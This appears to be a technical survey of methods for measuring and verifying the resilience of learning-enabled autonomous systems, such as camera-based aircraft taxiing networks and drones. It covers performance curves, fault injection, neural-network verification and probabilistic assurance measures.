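The basic tool is a graph of performance over time, Q(t), where 1 means normal performance and 0 means none. Many researchers call it a resilience curve, although *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve", since performance is the quantity on the graph. The approach goes back to 2003, when Bruneau and colleagues used it to measure resilience to earthquakes. Their measure, which *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) adapts to extreme weather, adds up the loss from the disruption at t₀ to full recovery at t₁:

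area lost = ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

The same curve also gives a lowest point, a recovery time and a rate of recovery. Suppose that Q for a taxiing aircraft falls linearly from 1 on the centreline to 0 at 5 metres from it. After a fault, Q for system A drops at once to 0.4, which is 3 metres off the line. It stays there for 5 seconds, then rises linearly to 1 over the next 10. The area lost is 0.6 × 5 for the flat part and half of 0.6 × 10 for the recovery, or 6 in total, equivalent to 6 seconds with no performance. Q for system B drops to 0.1, or 4.5 metres off the line, for 2 seconds and rises linearly to 1 over the next 4. The area lost is 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6.

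B has the better score and recovers in 6 seconds, compared with 15 for A. But if the wheels leave the pavement at 4 metres, B spends about 2.4 seconds on the grass, while A stays on the pavement. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) points out that the area treats depth and duration as interchangeable. Being 4.5 metres off for 2 seconds adds as much area as being half a metre off for 18.

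Their software tool therefore also reports the lowest performance reached (which they call robustness), the time spent below a threshold, and the share of lost performance the system regains. If performance falls from 1 to 0.4 and settles at 0.85, the system has regained 0.45 of the 0.6 it lost, or 75%. This last number matters for aircraft because a broken rotor stays broken, so performance may never fully recover.

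*Network resilience* (2020) describes a measure that deals with the grass more directly. It defines resilience as the probability that the system stays within both a maximum acceptable loss and a maximum acceptable recovery time. With a maximum loss of 0.8 and a maximum recovery time of 20 seconds, A passes and B fails.

The area is also a poor measure of loss after a crash, because Q stays at 0 and the loss then depends on when the tester ends the run. A crash 10 seconds into a run gives a loss of 20 units if the run lasts 30 seconds and 50 units if it lasts 60 seconds.

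### Injecting faults into drones

Serious failures are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. The tester runs the system without a fault, repeats the run with one, and compares the results. Van Beers and colleagues injected a physical fault by cutting pieces off propeller blades before take-off. Most studies inject faults in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

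In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues added random noise to the depth camera of a simulated drone that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The noise made obstacles look larger and blurrier, so the drone kept replanning its route.

| Noise in depth readings (standard deviation) | Flight time | Energy | Flights that reached the goal |
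|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124.3 s | 67.5 kJ | 100% |
| 0.5 m | 130.1 s | 69.1 kJ | 99% |
| 1.0 m | 155.4 s | 86.9 kJ | 95% |
| 1.5 m | 189.6 s | 108.2 kJ | 90% |
| 2.0 m | 261.7 s | 144.8 kJ | 82% |

At 1 metre of noise, 95% of flights still succeeded but took 25% longer, so flight time gives an earlier sign of trouble than the success rate. Wan and colleagues favour such mission-level measures over the usual failure rates for computer parts, which do not show how a fault spreads between components.

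*MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested faults in the computer itself. Radiation or voltage noise can flip a single bit in a calculation, and the program then continues with a wrong number and no error message. In each of four simulated environments, the researchers ran 100 flights without a fault and 300 with a single bit flip, split equally between the perception, planning and control software. They then ran 300 more with a small neural network monitoring the software for unusual internal values. When the network raised an alarm, the computer repeated the control calculation.

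| Environment | No fault | One bit flipped | Bit flipped, with detection and recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100.0% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm (no obstacles) | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| Dense obstacles | 85.0% | 75.3% | 84.7% |

The percentages are the share of flights that succeeded. Among dense obstacles, where a detour is most likely to end in a collision, one flipped bit lowered the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 1 to 18 points. The drop applies only to flights in which a bit flips, so the added risk per flight is the drop multiplied by the probability of a flip during a flight.

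Among successful flights, the slowest took up to 93.3% longer than without a fault. Excluding failed flights makes sense when measuring delay, but it could give a drone that crashes a better score than one that takes a long detour in the same situation. Neither study recorded Q over time, so their results show the total effect of a fault but not the shape of the recovery.

Hsiao and colleagues also found that faults in planning and control did more harm than faults in most parts of perception. The drone builds a map of small cells, and if one occupied cell is wrongly marked free, its neighbours still show the obstacle. This finding may not apply to a function like TaxiNet. The drone's navigation software was conventional, and only the fault detector had learned from data. TaxiNet has no such map and sends just two numbers straight to the steering. One corrupted estimate would probably still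 be harmless, but a flipped bit in the network's stored parameters would affect how it processes every later image.

Wan and colleagues tested lasting memory faults on a learned navigation system. The system tolerated a few wrong bits, but at higher error rates it took detours and eventually crashed.

Protection against faults can reduce a system's normal performance without the loss appearing in the performance curve. In the same paper, a performance model of a small commercial drone, the DJI Spark, predicted that missions would take 1.89 times as long with three copies of the drone's computer on board, because the extra weight and heat slowed it down. Engineers usually scale Q so that each system's own normal performance is 1, so the slower drone's curve would also start at 1.

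*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compares two controllers for a shape-changing drone, one learned and one that plans from an explicit model of the drone. In simulation, the researchers multiplied the four thrusters' strength by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1, pushed the drone and recorded whether it recovered. The learned controller, which had never trained on such a fault, recovered from considerable pushes, though from a much smaller range of them than with healthy thrusters. The model-based controller failed almost every test. The comparison is a little unfair to the model-based controller, because engineers can extend such controllers to estimate the fault and allow for it.

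### Measures from power grids, factories and household robots

Most recent measures of recovery come from outside aviation. In 2025, researchers evaluating agents trained to run a power grid timed degradation and restoration separately. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026), whose scope includes drone networks, also separates these times, noting that a long collapse time is good while a long recovery time is bad. A single duration would conflate them. In an aircraft, a slow decline gives the pilot or a backup system time to step in. To use the grid measures, engineers would have to record performance many times a second, because an aircraft can leave the runway within seconds. They would also need an undisturbed run of the same flight for comparison, which is easy in a simulator but impossible outdoors because wind conditions can't be reproduced exactly.

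A measure from manufacturing replaces the single fault with every combination of faults at once. Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, describe the state of a system by a list d = (d₁, …, dₙ), in which each entry runs from 0 (healthy) to 1 (completely failed). The resilience capacity is the set of all lists under which the system still meets every requirement:

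C = {d in [0, 1]ⁿ : every requirement holds}

The score is the volume of this set, and a volume of 1 would mean that the system survives any combination of these disturbances. For a taxiing aircraft, d₁ might be blur in the camera and d₂ weakness in the steering. If the aircraft stays within its limits exactly when both are below 0.5, the capacity is a square with an area of 0.25.

Matei and Zhenirovskyy study a production line with about 110 machines and 40 types of part. Testing one combination of worn machines means solving an optimisation problem with nearly 5,000 variables, so they train a classifier to predict the results and next test the combination whose predicted result is least certain. They also assume that if the line survives some level of wear, it survives any lesser level, which lets them label many combinations without testing them. With 1,281 tests, the classifier was right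 for 82% of combinations, compared with 50% for a simpler method. With 2,561 tests, it was right for 90%, compared with 71%.

The remaining mistakes are more often unsafe ones, in which a combination that is not survivable is labelled survivable. The published error tables appear to swap the true and predicted classes, because half of the test combinations were survivable and the totals do not match this. If the classes are swapped back, about 16% of the combinations that the better classifier labelled survivable were not.

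Several assumptions would need checking before anyone used this on an aircraft.

- **Less damage is never worse.** Learned perception can break this rule. TaxiNet's afternoon trouble came from the aircraft's own shadow, so a cloudier sky could well be easier for it than a clear one.
- **Damage is slow.** The factory has time to draw up a new schedule, and the test only asks whether a workable one could exist. A drone that loses a rotor must also survive the next second.
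- **Volumes are comparable.** Suppose engineers add eight more kinds of damage to the taxiing example, and the aircraft tolerates each up to 0.5 as before. The volume falls from 0.25 to about 0.001, although the aircraft has not changed.

The volume also treats every combination as equally likely, so weighting combinations by their real frequencies would be better if a team knew them. The thruster tests already come close to measuring capacity in flight, since they map the pushes a drone can recover from and show how much that region shrinks after a fault.

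The most elaborate of the recent proposals concerns embodied agents, AI systems that act through a body, in this case a simulated household robot. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) argues that a success rate hides how hard the agent had to work. Its recovery cost adds up the extra effort between a disruption and the return to acceptable progress:

recovery cost = (1 / W) × Σ (Δτ / τ*) × g

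For each step, Δτ is the time the step took, τ* is the normal time at that stage of the task, and g combines excess planning, excess movement and accumulated delay or risk. W is the normal amount of work that remained when the disruption occurred. If recovery takes 10 steps of normal length with g = 2, and W is 5, the cost is 4.

The paper also measures graceful extensibility, where performance declines gradually under growing stress instead of collapsing. The researchers raise the severity of the disturbance from 0 to 1 and find the highest severity at which the agent keeps a positive margin over its minimum standards. They call this the stress capacity.

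To test whether the numbers measure what they should, the team disturbed agents and checked the response. In successful runs, the mean recovery cost rose from 11.6 without disturbance to 36.3 with it (p < 0.001). It also rose with the severity of the stress, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical ordering). In a comparison of ten agent designs across 400 tasks, Reflexion and CoPAL had nearly the same success rate (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high.

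This is good evidence that recovery cost responds to trouble and adds information to the success rate. It is weaker evidence that recovery cost predicts anything, because nobody checked whether agents with high recovery costs failed more often later, or in a real kitchen. A low recovery cost also isn't always a good sign. ReAct had the lowest of any design, 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of its tasks. When the team modified an agent to improve its graceful extensibility, its recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6.

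The calculation of stress capacity would have to change for an aircraft. The margin is the average of several of the worst ratios of performance to its required minimum, minus 1. If one ratio is 0.8 and another is 1.3, the average is 1.05 and the margin is positive, even though the agent has failed one requirement. That may be tolerable for a robot tidying a room, but an aircraft's good progress along the taxiway cannot make up for leaving it. Aircraft would need the paper's stricter margin, which uses only the worst ratio. Engineers would also need normal values for each phase of flight, and measured flight data in place of the language model that grades some of the household robot's behaviour.

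### Deceived sensors

All these measures assume that somebody knows the true performance. An attacker can make that assumption false by feeding an aircraft false position signals. If the false signal shifts by 10 centimetres a second and the aircraft follows it, the aircraft is 3 metres off the centreline after 30 seconds. It has then lost 9 units on the scale used for systems A and B, but its own record shows no loss.

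Sierchio, Bookman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring robustness and resilience against counters on autonomous platforms*, address deception because it is harder to detect than other attacks. They propose measures of how well an estimate withstands manipulation and apply them to target tracking, autonomous control and automatic target recognition. The measures mainly follow the process over time instead of scoring only the final result. This suits slow deception, in which each reading looks plausible and only the trend is wrong. On an aircraft, the tester would also need an independent record of position, such as one from a surveyed track or a ground-based camera that the attacker cannot reach.

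Tests that measure lost performance and recovery are still at an early stage. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) conclude in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* that most existing assessment methods have limitations when applied to cyber resilience. The closest thing to a repeatable experiment is by Weisman, Kott and colleagues (2023), who attack a truck with malware as it drives a route and record how well it resists and recovers. An aircraft version would need much stricter safeguards, because an aircraft in flight cannot roll to a stop when it loses its functions, as a truck usually can.

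### Does the result depend on the choice of Q?

The main objection to performance curves is that the tester chooses both what to measure and what to break, and can get almost any ranking by choosing differently. Systems A and B show how easily this happens with Q. Here are the same two runs with three definitions:

| Definition of Q | Area lost by A | Area lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 1 on the centreline to 0 at 5 m | 6.0 | 3.6 |
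| 1 within 1.5 m of the centreline, 0 beyond | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 within 4 m of the centreline, 0 beyond | 0.0 | 2.4 |

B wins twice and then loses, although neither aircraft has moved differently.

In real systems, whether a drone has recovered also depends on how performance is measured. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports drones that kept navigating through cluttered rooms and forests after a rotor failed, even though such a failure can make the whole drone spin at high speed. They recovered in terms of progress towards the goal, but might never have regained a steady heading. The drone in *Towards Resilient Autonomous Navigation of Drones* (Santamaria-Navarro, Thakker and colleagues, 2019) runs three position estimators side by side, restarts any that fail, switches to simpler flight modes as the estimates get worse, and lands as a last resort.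 If Q is based on the mission, the landing would count as a total loss, even though it may be exactly what a safety engineer wants.

The timescale of the measurement also matters. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2026), about a project funded by the US defence department, examines what happens between a drop in an AI system's performance and the arrival of a re-engineered solution. The project's list of testable requirements includes finding the root cause, preparing the operators and retesting. By this standard, TaxiNet recovered from its dawn failures only through retraining, and a performance curve of a single 30-second run could not show that.

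One reply is that Q should come from a safety requirement fixed before the test. Testers then couldn't choose the definition that makes the product look best, and the pavement edge at 4 metres is a better reason for a threshold than convenience. But somebody still has to judge whether the limit should be 1.5 metres or 4. Reporting the lowest point, the recovery time and the area together helps more, because readers would see B's 4.5-metre excursion whatever the area was.

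Even with Q settled, the tester has to decide where a drop begins and ends. Koenig and colleagues applied their tool to four classifiers that identify gases in a pipeline as the sensors wear out. They scored each classifier's antifragility, meaning whether it improves from one disruption to the next. The classifier that never updated itself performed worst overall but got the highest antifragility score. When they changed the method for detecting drops, that classifier's score almost doubled, two others fell to 0, and the fourth had only one drop left, too few to calculate a score.

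*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) uses a trained model to mark the stages of each performance curve. The training data were 365 simulated failures of wireless networks. On new network failures, the best models' overall resilience scores differed from those based on the reference labels by an average of 0.35% to 0.82%. Without retraining, the error was 1.65% to 9.56% on a simulated airport where bad weather caused queues of aircraft. Automation makes the stage boundaries consistent between analysts, but the model has learned one team's way of drawing them. The simulated networks also failed and recovered at clearly defined times, and the stages would be harder to mark for a taxiing aircraft that repeatedly moves in and out of its limits.

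### Does it depend on the choice of faults?

A single performance curve records a system's response to one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that one curve reveals little about the system's general capacity to cope, and that sets of curves from many disruptions reveal more. The timing of a disruption alone can change the result, as it did with the sensor blackouts in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*.

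One way to measure lost performance is to sample many faults and average the losses, as *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* does for weather damage. However, an average can obscure a rare, severe loss. If 99 faults each reduce performance by 1 unit and one reduces it by 300, the mean loss is only about 4 units. The paper treats the whole distribution of losses as the description of resilience, and for aircraft the largest losses in that distribution are the ones to examine.

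Random sampling may never reach the worst outcomes. Wan and colleagues estimate that one simulated drone flight takes about 4 minutes, so 1,000 runs of one scenario take 2.8 days, and dangerous faults tend to cluster in small regions that random tests miss. A directed search finds them faster. *Avis* (2021) injects sensor failures into ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots, and organises the search by operating mode, because the same failure can be harmless in one mode and dangerous in another. It found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as efficiently as an existing method. When the researchers reintroduced five known bugs, Avis exposed all five and the existing method exposed none. Avis also found ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers have confirmed.

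A search that targets dangerous faults cannot give a fair estimate of the average loss in performance, because it tests those faults far more often than they would occur in service. A team would need random samples to estimate the average loss and a directed search to find the worst losses. Even then, both methods could miss a harmful fault among the combinations they didn't test.

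## Proving how large a disturbance a network tolerates

A network's inputs vary continuously, so between any two tested images there are countless others on which it might behave differently. Researchers in formal verification therefore trust a claim of resilience only if it holds for every disturbance in a stated set, such as all those that change no pixel value by more than 1%. They try to prove mathematically that the network's output stays acceptable under all of them. A successful proof removes the worry that the tester chose only faults the network could handle. A failed attempt often reveals an input on which the network goes wrong, which engineers can use for retraining.

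### Local robustness and the certified radius

The basic claim, local robustness, concerns one input at a time. If x is an image and f(x) is the network's estimate of the aircraft's position, the network is locally robust at x when

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

A network tolerates disturbances of up to ε around an image x if every image x′ within a distance ε of x gives an estimate within δ of the estimate for x. For a taxiing aircraft, δ might be half a metre. A network that picks one of several options must instead make the same choice for every such x′ as for x.

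The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which someone has proved the claim, so the network may tolerate more. The proof limits only how far the estimate moves. If the estimate for x was already 2 metres out, a proof with δ = 0.5 still allows an error of 2.5 metres.

A Lipschitz bound covers all inputs at once. It is a number K such that, for every pair of inputs,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K‖x′ − x‖

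A network with such a bound has a certified radius of at least δ/K everywhere. Suppose K is 4 metres per unit of distance, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Noise that changes every value by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.01 × √216,000, or about 4.65, so the bound allows an error of 4 × 4.65, or about 18.6 metres, which makes it useless on a runway. To guarantee an error below 1.5 metres, the noise would have to stay under about 0.0008 per value, about a fifth of the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record.

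The bound is so large because it covers the worst case, in which all 216,000 changes push the estimate the same way. Random noise mostly cancels out. If the network responded linearly with the same sensitivity, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would typically move the estimate by only 4 × 0.01 metres, or 4 centimetres. An engineer worried about an attacker needs the worst-case bound. The 4-centimetre figure is more informative for ordinary sensor noise, but it does not guarantee a limit on how far the estimate moves.

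### How a verifier decides a claim

Most of the networks in this work are built from ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with one input and two such nodes:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The output y is 0 at x = 0. The claim to check is that y stays within 1.5 of this value whenever x is between −1 and 1.

A verifier usually starts with rough bounds. Each of the two nodes outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. The claim is that y is at most 1.5, so these bounds neither prove nor disprove it. The upper bound of 2 is loose because it assumes both nodes can output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

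The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second node is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the claim, so the verifier has proved it. With δ = 0.8, the claim would be false, and the verifier could return x = 0.9 as a counterexample.

Lipschitz bounds are loose in the same way. A quick way to get one is to multiply together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. Here that gives √2 × √2 = 2, although the true constant is 1. In a deep network, the excess can multiply from layer to layer.

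Splitting gives exact answers, but each node can double the number of cases. A network with 300 nodes could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly 10⁹⁰, so verifiers depend on most of them never arising. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The test case in *Reluplex* was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells the aircraft that it is clear of conflict, or that it should turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified flight hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each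 has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous function.

The verifier looks for an input that would break the required property, temporarily allowing some nodes to violate the ReLU rule and then repairing them one by one. It puts off splitting on a node until it has repaired that node five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

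The team proved that, under stated conditions, none of the 42 networks tested ever gives a "clear of conflict" advisory when an intruder is directly ahead. On another property, the verifier, Reluplex, found a real fault, an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Reluplex ran out of time on one property altogether, and on four of the 45 networks for another.

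The same paper measured local robustness at five arbitrary input points of one network, defining the size of a change as the largest change in any single input value. At the first point, Reluplex found a change of no more than 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could, so the largest change the network tolerates there is between 0.025 and 0.05. Proofs for larger changes took far longer. At the fifth point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

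### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools performed on a common set of problems. Three of the tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the property that Reluplex had failed to settle. For the property with four timeouts, Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours on each network it could handle. The verifier PyRAT, running on a machine with a graphics processor, took less than three seconds on each of the 45 questions that appear to correspond to that property.

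| Network | Claim to decide | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice is sensible in specified encounters | 186 | 186 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | Output stays close to a simple linear formula | 60 | 60 |
| Collins Aerospace predictor of a component's remaining life | Prediction is robust, changes in the right direction or stays in range | 62 | 62 |
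| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Label survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 18 |
| Six image classifiers, with many questions picked for difficulty | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 60 | 38 |

These results contradict *Bounding the Black Box*, an April 2026 paper on certifying AI statistically, which calls formal verification intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. That is a fair description of the worst case, but VGG-16 has far more neurons. In practice, the network's size, the size of the disturbance and how the developers trained the network together limit verifiers.

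Training can make a network's robustness easier to prove but lower its accuracy. The classifiers in the last row of the table came from training methods designed for such proofs. One of them, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel value, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. Another, trained for changes of 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Such accuracy would be too low for a runway detector on an aircraft, but these figures come from small pictures of everyday objects, and runways may be easier.

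A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that its results were therefore not strictly guaranteed to be correct. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about two small vision transformers, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of that test had removed most of the images with counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs, and ACT received ten penalties in other parts of the competition. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which seems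 the minimum a certifier should require for a flight function.

Valentin and colleagues write that formal analysis cannot be applied directly to a network whose behaviour comes from data, but the competition shows that engineers can apply it once someone has stated a precise property to prove. "Find the corners of the runway" is not a precise property, because no formula defines which images contain a runway. Some researchers therefore prove only that a network's answers are stable. According to *LARD 2.0*, Kouvaros and colleagues have done so for networks that locate key points in an image to work out an aircraft's position. Prophecy, a NASA tool that Brat describes in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, instead infers a region of inputs in which the network seems to behave consistently, then tries to prove that it does.

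ACAS Xu is easier in this respect because the original table defines the correct advice. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that the proofs cover only selected properties, and that nobody has formally proved that the networks agree with the table everywhere.

### Following the aircraft round the loop

All of these proofs concern a single pass through a network. They can show that ACAS Xu advises a turn, but not that the turn avoids the other aircraft. Engineers use closed-loop reachability for that, which calculates every state the aircraft could reach over time.

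For taxiing, the method divides all combinations of position and heading into small cells. A verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angles that the network could command anywhere in a cell. The equations of motion then give the positions and headings the aircraft could have one step later. For example, in one cell the Caravan might be between 4.00 and 4.17 metres from the centreline and point between 2.0 and 2.5 degrees away from it, with a steering command between −5 and −3 degrees. At 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and rear wheels, the aircraft would after one second be between 4.17 and 4.39 metres out, with a heading between −3.0 and −0.5 degrees. That region overlaps at least a dozen cells of similar size. The analysis marks them all as reachable and repeats the calculation from each.

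The method overstates where the aircraft can go because it counts a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft could touch only a corner. The aircraft is therefore safe if all the reachable cells are on the runway, but the result is inconclusive if any are not.

A camera makes this much harder. Verification requires knowing which images the aircraft could see from a given position, and no equation supplies them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with the generator from a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as how much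 of a centreline dash is in view. The generator and the taxiing network are then joined into a single network with four inputs in place of an image. The rest of the analysis can proceed as it would for an aircraft that reads its position directly.

To keep the calculation manageable, the team used a taxiing network that works on greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original images were full-size and in colour, and that the team also had to replace its first generator with a simpler one that imitates it. Shrinking the image greatly reduces the possible error. Noise of 0.01 per value on 128 values has a length of only 0.11, so a Lipschitz constant of 4 would allow an error of 0.45 metres instead of 18.6.

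Using 16,384 cells, Sydney Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft will stay on a runway whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, wherever on the runway it starts, if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards, probably because it has no room left to turn. The researchers also proved that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it will reach a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remain there.

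This result is much stronger than a success rate because it covers every path from those starting points. But it holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. The guarantee therefore excludes dawn light and runway crossings, which caused failures in the network that Fremont and colleagues tested. The team checked how closely the generator could match each of its training images, which is a sensible test of whether it had learned them but can't detect conditions missing from those images.

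Latent variables also make the analysis less precise. They have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range of values corresponds to real conditions, and a cautious analyst has to choose a wide one. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove them, so that each position gives exactly one image. In a simulated braking system and three standard control exercises, the resulting bounds on how safely each system met its requirement were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. However, the model can no longer represent how light and weather change what the camera sees from the same position, and those effects are much of what a resilience measure is supposed to cover.

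### Fog, glare and dirty lenses

Many critics of robustness proofs accept the mathematics but object to the distance used to measure a disturbance. The disturbances that matter to a pilot are fog, glare and dirt on the lens, and the amount by which pixel values change describes these poorly. Sydney Katz and colleagues make this point about earlier work on taxiing, which considered noise and so missed changes in lighting and skid marks.

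The distance between two images can be a misleading measure of how much the difference matters. In the 360 by 200 image, brightening every value by 0.1 is a change of length 46.5, though most people would barely care. Blotting out a centreline dash that covers 200 pixels, by changing each of their three colour values by 0.5, is a change of length only 12.2. A proof with a radius large enough to cover the brightening would also have to cover the missing dash, along with a vast number of images that no camera would ever take. Measuring distance by the largest change to any value correctly ranks the missing dash as the larger change, but a radius of 0.5 around a mid-grey image then includes every possible image.

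The obvious reply is to vary physical quantities instead of pixels. A crude model of fog blends the image I with a uniform grey g:

I(a) = (1 − a)I + ag

Here a is the density of the fog, from 0 for clear air to 1 for a blank grey view. An engineer can add this formula in front of the network as an extra layer and have the verifier check every a from 0 to 0.3. This reduces the disturbance from 216,000 dimensions to one and gives an answer that a pilot or a certifier can understand.

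This works well for geometry because a runway is a flat shape of known size. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models how the aircraft's position determines the image of the runway and builds that relation into the network. The task of proving a whole landing safe can then be split into several robustness problems for an ordinary verifier. Geng and colleagues agree that such models suit runways but consider them poor at unstructured scenes.

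Changes in lighting are harder to describe mathematically, so Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train an image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. The generator reproduced unseen images of the taxiing and braking scenes more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. The analysis lets the conditions change freely within their ranges at every step. This is cautious, because a proof that covers lighting that changes between images also covers constant lighting.

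Their closed-loop proofs cover only emergency braking. With an older generator in place of the camera, their method proved every starting state either safe or unsafe, where the best previous verifier had left 38% undecided. For the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it decided more than 80% of starting states using the new generator. There is no comparable result yet for an aircraft taxiing or landing in varying light.

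Describing disturbances by physical parameters does not make large ones easy to verify, either. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft.

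Above all, any mistake in the model of the disturbance carries over into the proof. Real fog thickens with distance and blurs edges, but the blending formula reproduces neither effect. Akinwande and colleagues accept that their guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generated images are faithful, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for describing mathematically the images a system might encounter. The proof also covers only the parameters someone thought to include. A valid proof over every time of day, cloud condition and level of rain would not reveal a problem at runway crossings if nobody had included crossings.

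## Estimating the probability that a flight stays within its safety limits

Aviation's safety targets are probabilities that apply to the whole aircraft, whereas a proof shows only whether a network tolerates a stated set of disturbances. Researchers who build safety cases therefore want to express resilience as a probability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It might include the claim that an aircraft will not leave the runway while taxiing, and a regulator would want to know how likely that claim is to be true.

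A probability can combine the effects of the camera, the network, the controller and any runtime monitor in one figure that engineers can compare directly with a safety target. It can also be useful where a proof would fail, for example when some images would mislead the network but the aircraft rarely encounters them.

### Assurance measures

Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who work for the NASA contractor KBR, developed this view for a taxiing unmanned aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. They start with an assurance property, a statement about the system that is either true or false. Theirs is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. The assurance measure is the estimated probability that the property holds:

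Pr(|CTE| < 2 m)

CTE is the true cross-track error. The 2-metre limit is a performance limit that the team's industrial partners obtained from professional pilots. For the corresponding safety property, the limit is half the runway's width.

An assurance measure differs from the network's accuracy, which is how close its estimates are to the truth. If the network correctly estimates that the aircraft is 2.5 metres off the line, it is perfectly accurate but the property is false. The property can also be true when the estimate is wrong, for example when the aircraft is on the line and the estimate is half a metre out. Whether the property then stays true depends on the controller, the aircraft's speed and inertia, and the next few images.

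### Forecasting where the aircraft will be

The team calculates the probability with a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a set of quantities linked by conditional probabilities, such as the chance of each position given a particular image. A dynamic network repeats these links at successive moments, so the state at one moment affects the state at the next.

The model divides the aircraft's true distance from the centreline into nine ranges. Seven lie within 2 metres, and the other two cover the rest of the runway on either side. At each moment, the model first predicts the position from the previous one and from the network's previous estimates of position and heading, because those estimates determined the steering. The probabilities used in this prediction come from simulated taxi runs.

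The model then corrects the prediction using the current image. A separate classifier, made of 280 decision trees (sets of if-then rules learned from data), gives a probability for each of the nine ranges. Suppose the prediction gives a 10% chance that the aircraft is beyond the 2-metre limit, and the current image is four times as likely if the aircraft is beyond the limit as if it is within it. The odds of being beyond the limit become 0.1 × 4 to 0.9, so the probability rises to 0.4 / 1.3, or about 31%.

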